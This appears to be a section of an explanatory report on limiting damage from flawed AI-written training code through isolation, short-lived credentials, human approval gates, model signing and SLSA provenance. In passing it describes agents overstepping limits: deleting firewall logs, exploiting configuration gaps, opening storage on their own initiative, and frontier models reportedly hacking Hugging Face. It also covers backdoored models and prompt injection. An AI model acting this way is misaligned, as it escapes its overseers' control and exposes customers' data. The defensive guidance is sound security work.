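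## Limiting what flawed code can reach

Review, scanning and testing will miss some flaws, so a team also has to limit the damage those flaws can do. It can assume that its training job will one day run an attacker's command, and set up its machines so that there is little for the command to steal or change.

### Keeping strangers' files away from customer photographs

In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) course *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development*, Wheeler warns against giving an agent three things at once: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three blocks the usual route for stealing data.

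The same idea applies to training jobs. The shop needs files from strangers, customer photographs and an internet connection, but no single job needs all of them.

| Job | Strangers' files | Customer photographs | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes and tests the code | Yes | No, it uses public pictures | Approved package and model sources only |
| Download and conversion | Yes | No | The same sources and the listed picture sites |
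| Training | Converted model, checked pictures and approved packages | Yes, but it can't change them | None |
| Serving | Customers' uploads | Only the one in each request | Answers requests but can't start connections |

The download job loads the university group's model and converts it to a safe format, so any code hidden in the file runs on a machine with no customer photographs or credentials. If a hijacked package later runs inside the training job, it can read the photographs but can't send them anywhere directly. It can still put a backdoor in the model or hide data in the model's parameters for someone to recover later.

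*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This arrangement also brings the shop much closer to that advice, because the agent writes training code using public pictures and isn't logged in to the shop's cloud account.

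### What isolation costs a research team

A team uses a disposable machine for one job and then deletes it, which removes any login keys or scripts an attacker left on it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. A virtual machine is usually safer than a container, because containers share the host's operating system kernel and a kernel flaw can let code escape.

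The drawback is that every run starts empty, so the data must be copied in again. If the shop had 50,000 photographs of 2 megabytes each, copying all 100 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take at least 13 minutes. Ten experiments a day would mean more than two hours of waiting, often with an expensive GPU idle. Attaching a read-only disk that already holds the photographs avoids most of the wait.

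Credentials are harder to limit because agents often inherit them. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* reports that many developers let agents run commands without approval and with the developer's full permissions. Wheeler recommends giving the agent access to the project folder instead of the whole home directory, and issuing any access tokens it needs under a separate identity.

The training job can receive a temporary key that lets it read one folder and write one new model file. ASD's guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job ends. The LiteLLM master key that leaked in May 2026 still worked in October, long after a one-hour key would have expired. But a three-day training run has to renew a short-lived key, and an attacker's code inside the job can use the renewed key too. Renewal can also fail and stop the run, so the job should save checkpoints.

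Network restrictions probably slow researchers most, because each new dataset or library may come from a site that isn't on the approved list. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such a list where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The gateway should also block uploads, because an attacker's code could otherwise send the organization's files to the attacker's own account on an approved model hub.

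The team has to test the restrictions from inside the machine, because a configuration mistake can leave a connection open, as it did in Anthropic's July 2026 incident. The US agencies advise teams to expect that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes.

### Actions that need a person's approval

Having to approve every command would soon make people careless. If an agent asked 120 times a day and each answer took 30 seconds, approvals would take an hour a day. The shop could let the agent edit files and run tests freely inside the disposable machine, and require approval only to install new software, change permissions or release a model. Five such requests a day, at three minutes each, would take 15 minutes, and each would get much more attention.

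| Action | What the approver checks | What approval can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package | Exact name, publisher, age and version | Invented names and very new malicious releases |
| Changing permissions | Access before and after the change | Public storage, open services and overly broad roles |
| Releasing a model | Code version, data checks, test results and file checksum | Accidental releases and some altered models |

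ASD's ACSC says that people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. In one invented scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. A rule in the cloud account or package mirror would stop the deletion, but an instruction in the agent's prompt might not.

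The approver also needs to be suspicious of requests for more access. Koul argues in *The VibeSec Reckoning* (2026) that agents tend to take the easiest path and often recommend insecure configurations.

*Secure Coding in the Age of AI Agents and Worms* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off code that runs during installation unless somebody has reviewed it. Python's installer can do much of this by accepting only prebuilt packages, though some research libraries don't offer them. The setting wouldn't stop malicious code that runs later, when Python starts or a program imports the package.

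### How model signing works

Isolation doesn't protect the classifier once it leaves the training machine. Anyone who can write to the storage bucket could replace it before the serving job loads it. A digital signature lets the serving job detect the replacement. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

OpenSSF maintains a free model-signing tool that works with any model format or size. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. Signing and checking a model involves five steps:

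1. The tool computes a checksum, or hash, of every file in the model: hᵢ = H(fileᵢ). It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, M.
2. The signer signs the manifest: σ = Sign(private key, M). The signature σ goes in a small file that travels with the model.
3. Before loading anything, the serving job checks that σ is valid for M and that it came from the expected signer.
4. The serving job computes the hashes again and compares them with M. A single changed byte makes this check fail.
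5. If both checks pass, the job loads the same copy that it checked, without downloading the model again.

The order matters because a check after loading would come too late for a pickle file.

The signer can use an ordinary key pair, but someone must then keep the private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that identity for about ten minutes. A public log records each signature, along with the signer's identity and the time, so a company that wants to keep those details private can use its own keys with OpenSSF's tool.

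The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to specify both the signer's expected identity and the provider that confirmed it. Without this requirement, an attacker could sign a malicious model with their own account and pass the check.

Suppose the university group signs its packaging classifier with an account unrelated to its Hugging Face login. An attacker who steals the Hugging Face password can replace the file but can't produce the right signature, so the shop's job won't load it. If the attacker also controls the signing account, the malicious file passes the check. A signature made before upload can also protect users if someone breaks into Hugging Face itself. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* reports that OpenAI's frontier models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face in July 2026.

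The shop doesn't need the university's signature if it keeps its own copy of a starting model it has checked and stores the checksum elsewhere. Signing is more useful when many people load the model or its publisher updates it often.

### Why a signed model can still be dangerous

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. In the example with 500 blue stickers, the altered code produces a backdoored classifier, and an automated pipeline signs it correctly. Every hash matches, but the classifier still grants fraudulent refunds. LiteLLM's release pipeline likewise signed a malicious version in October 2026.

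Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the hash as a way to detect tampering after training. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* lists other risks, including vulnerable training software and poisoned data. A signature on the finished model can't reveal either, because both affect the model before anyone signs it.

Provenance, a record of how somebody made an artifact, gives more information. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for making such records trustworthy. Its build levels are:

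| Level | Requirement | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of the build | Helps find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Makes forgery harder and reveals later changes |
| 3 | The service separates builds and keeps its signing key away from the code they run | Stops a malicious build from forging its record or interfering with another build |

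For the shop, a "build" would be a training run. Level 3 matters most if an AI-written script turns out to be malicious, because the script can't read the signing key and use it to sign a false record of which code produced the model. The record should contain the version of the training code, the container image, the starting model and a hash of the photographs. SLSA doesn't guarantee a complete list of inputs, so the shop has to make sure its record includes the data.

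Provenance records wouldn't reveal the stickers, because they would correctly list the altered code. But if someone found the false labels six months later, the shop could use the records to find every model trained with that code. Without the records, it might have to withdraw all its models.

Level 3 is hard to reach for long training runs because many hosted build services are designed for jobs that finish within hours and need no GPU. Researchers who train a promising model on their own machine also have to retrain it on the approved service before releasing it. Retraining is cheap for the shop's classifier but could cost millions for a large language model.

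Signatures also stop matching when a team changes the model's files. Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits to save memory, creates a new file that needs its own signature. In a submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes that developers sign training data, full-precision parameters, quantized copies and individual outputs. The shop would gain little from signing every output, but signing the training data would help it fill gaps in its records.

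### Controls for the shop and for a larger company

The shop has one employee and a small budget, so it should start with the controls that protect the most for the least work:

1. Run the agent on a disposable virtual machine that has the project's code but no customer photographs or cloud credentials.
2. Download and convert outside files in one job, and train in another that has no internet access.
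3. Give the training job a temporary key that can read the photographs and write only to a new model folder.
4. Require the employee's approval for new packages, permission changes and model releases. Enforce this in accounts that the agent can't control.
5. After the label comparison and accuracy tests, store the approved model's checksum where neither the agent nor the training job can change it. Make the serving job check it before loading.
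6. Keep the previous approved model, so that the shop can switch back quickly.

The first two steps would have protected the customer photographs when the attacker replaced the university's model. Step 5 would stop an outsider from using an exposed MLflow server to replace the finished classifier. None of the isolation steps would detect the blue stickers, so the label comparison has to come before approval.

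A company that serves models to many customers needs stricter controls, because one bad release could affect all of them:

1. Use separate cloud accounts for research, release training and serving, so that a stolen research key doesn't work in the other two.
2. Train release models from reviewed code on a service that meets SLSA Level 3, and record hashes of the data and starting model.
3. Make the serving platform reject any model without the expected signature and provenance.
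4. Require two people to approve each release with physical security keys, because stolen tokens were enough to approve the malicious LiteLLM release.
5. Send agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, and store its logs where agents can't edit them.
6. Practise shutting down an agent, revoking its keys and restoring an older model. After a real incident, test the isolation again before restarting the agent.

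These rules would make everyday research very slow. The company can apply looser rules to experiments that use only public data, as long as nobody can move code or models from those experiments into production without going through the release process.

### Official guidance and its evidence

Since a September 2026 executive order, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so some recent documents cover more than their titles suggest. The joint document by NIST, the NSA and CISA defines agents broadly enough to include coding agents, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its ten practices are voluntary.

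*Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, gives the most direct official advice on AI-written code. Vibe coding means having an AI tool write software from plain-language instructions. The Centre recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, and gives a prototype without sensitive data as a lower-risk example. The shop's prototype would no longer fit that example once it used customer photographs.

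NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* covers software in general, and a supplement, SP 800-218A, covers AI model development. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update to the framework. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. One planned part, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, would fit the shop's classifier well. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gave mid-2026 as the target for a public draft of this part, but the project page still had only an outline on 20 October.

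In March 2026, technical leaders at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations as things stood, according to Computer Weekly, though they also saw promise in it.

| Date | Source | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | NIST, SP 800-218A | Developing AI models securely | Final |
| 17 December 2025 | Booth and colleagues | Developing software securely | Draft |
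| 8 January 2026 | NIST, control overlay | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline, with the full series planned for 2027 |
| 24 March 2026 | NCSC | AI-written code | Speech and blog post |
| 1 May 2026 | ASD's ACSC, CISA, NSA, NCSC and others | AI agents | Published guidance |
| October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Incidents while training and testing agents | Voluntary practices |
| 26 October 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | AI-written code | Published guidance |

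OpenSSF's course and signing tool add practical detail, but they come from industry rather than government. So does the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which aims to extend signing to tamper-proof records about models. None of these documents focuses on AI-written training code.

Their recommendations are based mostly on established security practice. NIST built its development framework from existing industry documents. ASD's guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios and includes no measurements of how well its controls work. It also warns that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security.

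There are still good reasons to follow the advice. A machine can't leak a key it doesn't have, and incidents such as the LiteLLM theft show what happens when a key has too much access. But nobody seems to have measured how much these controls reduce successful attacks on machine learning teams, or how much research time they take up.

Agencies and companies also disagree about what counts as an incident. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings in which Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October document adds the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, but it treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. So an agent that opens the shop's storage bucket on its own initiative could count,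 but one that opens it because of text in a README would not, even though both expose the photographs equally.

### Who should carry the burden

The Canadian Centre says that users remain responsible for directing the tool and validating its results, and Wheeler says the same of developers. The argument for this is that only the shop knows its job handles customer photographs and can decide whether to release the classifier.

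But many users can't judge the code. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident they could catch security flaws in AI output, but their performance didn't match their confidence. The paper also reports that organisations often haven't decided who should review such code. Knowing about a flaw may not stop firms from deploying the code. In a survey by Checkmarx, which sells security tools, 75% of firms admitted that they at least sometimes deploy code they know is vulnerable.

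Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, places more responsibility on tool makers. In a speech reported by Computer Weekly, he said that coding tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" to avoid introducing vulnerabilities. A tool maker can improve the code of millions of users at once, including people who have never heard of pickle. It can't know whether the shop trusts a particular model file, but its agent could ask the shop before turning off a protection.

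Package and model hosts can also protect people who take no precautions. OpenSSF presents Kaggle's work with Sigstore as an example for other platforms. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, says NVIDIA is also adopting the standard for its model catalogue. GitHub's change to risky workflows protected projects whose maintainers had forgotten about old branches. However, hosts can't guarantee that a signed model is harmless, and strict identity checks could exclude volunteers who publish anonymously.

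CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code”* divides responsibility among users, developers, large software producers, policymakers and industry leaders. This is reasonable but doesn't settle who should act on a particular flaw. A practical rule is to give each task to whoever can do it for the most people without knowing their projects. Under this rule, library and tool makers would make safe loading the default, and hosts would verify publishers and remove malicious files quickly. A shop that stores customers' photographs would still have to decide which jobs can read them.
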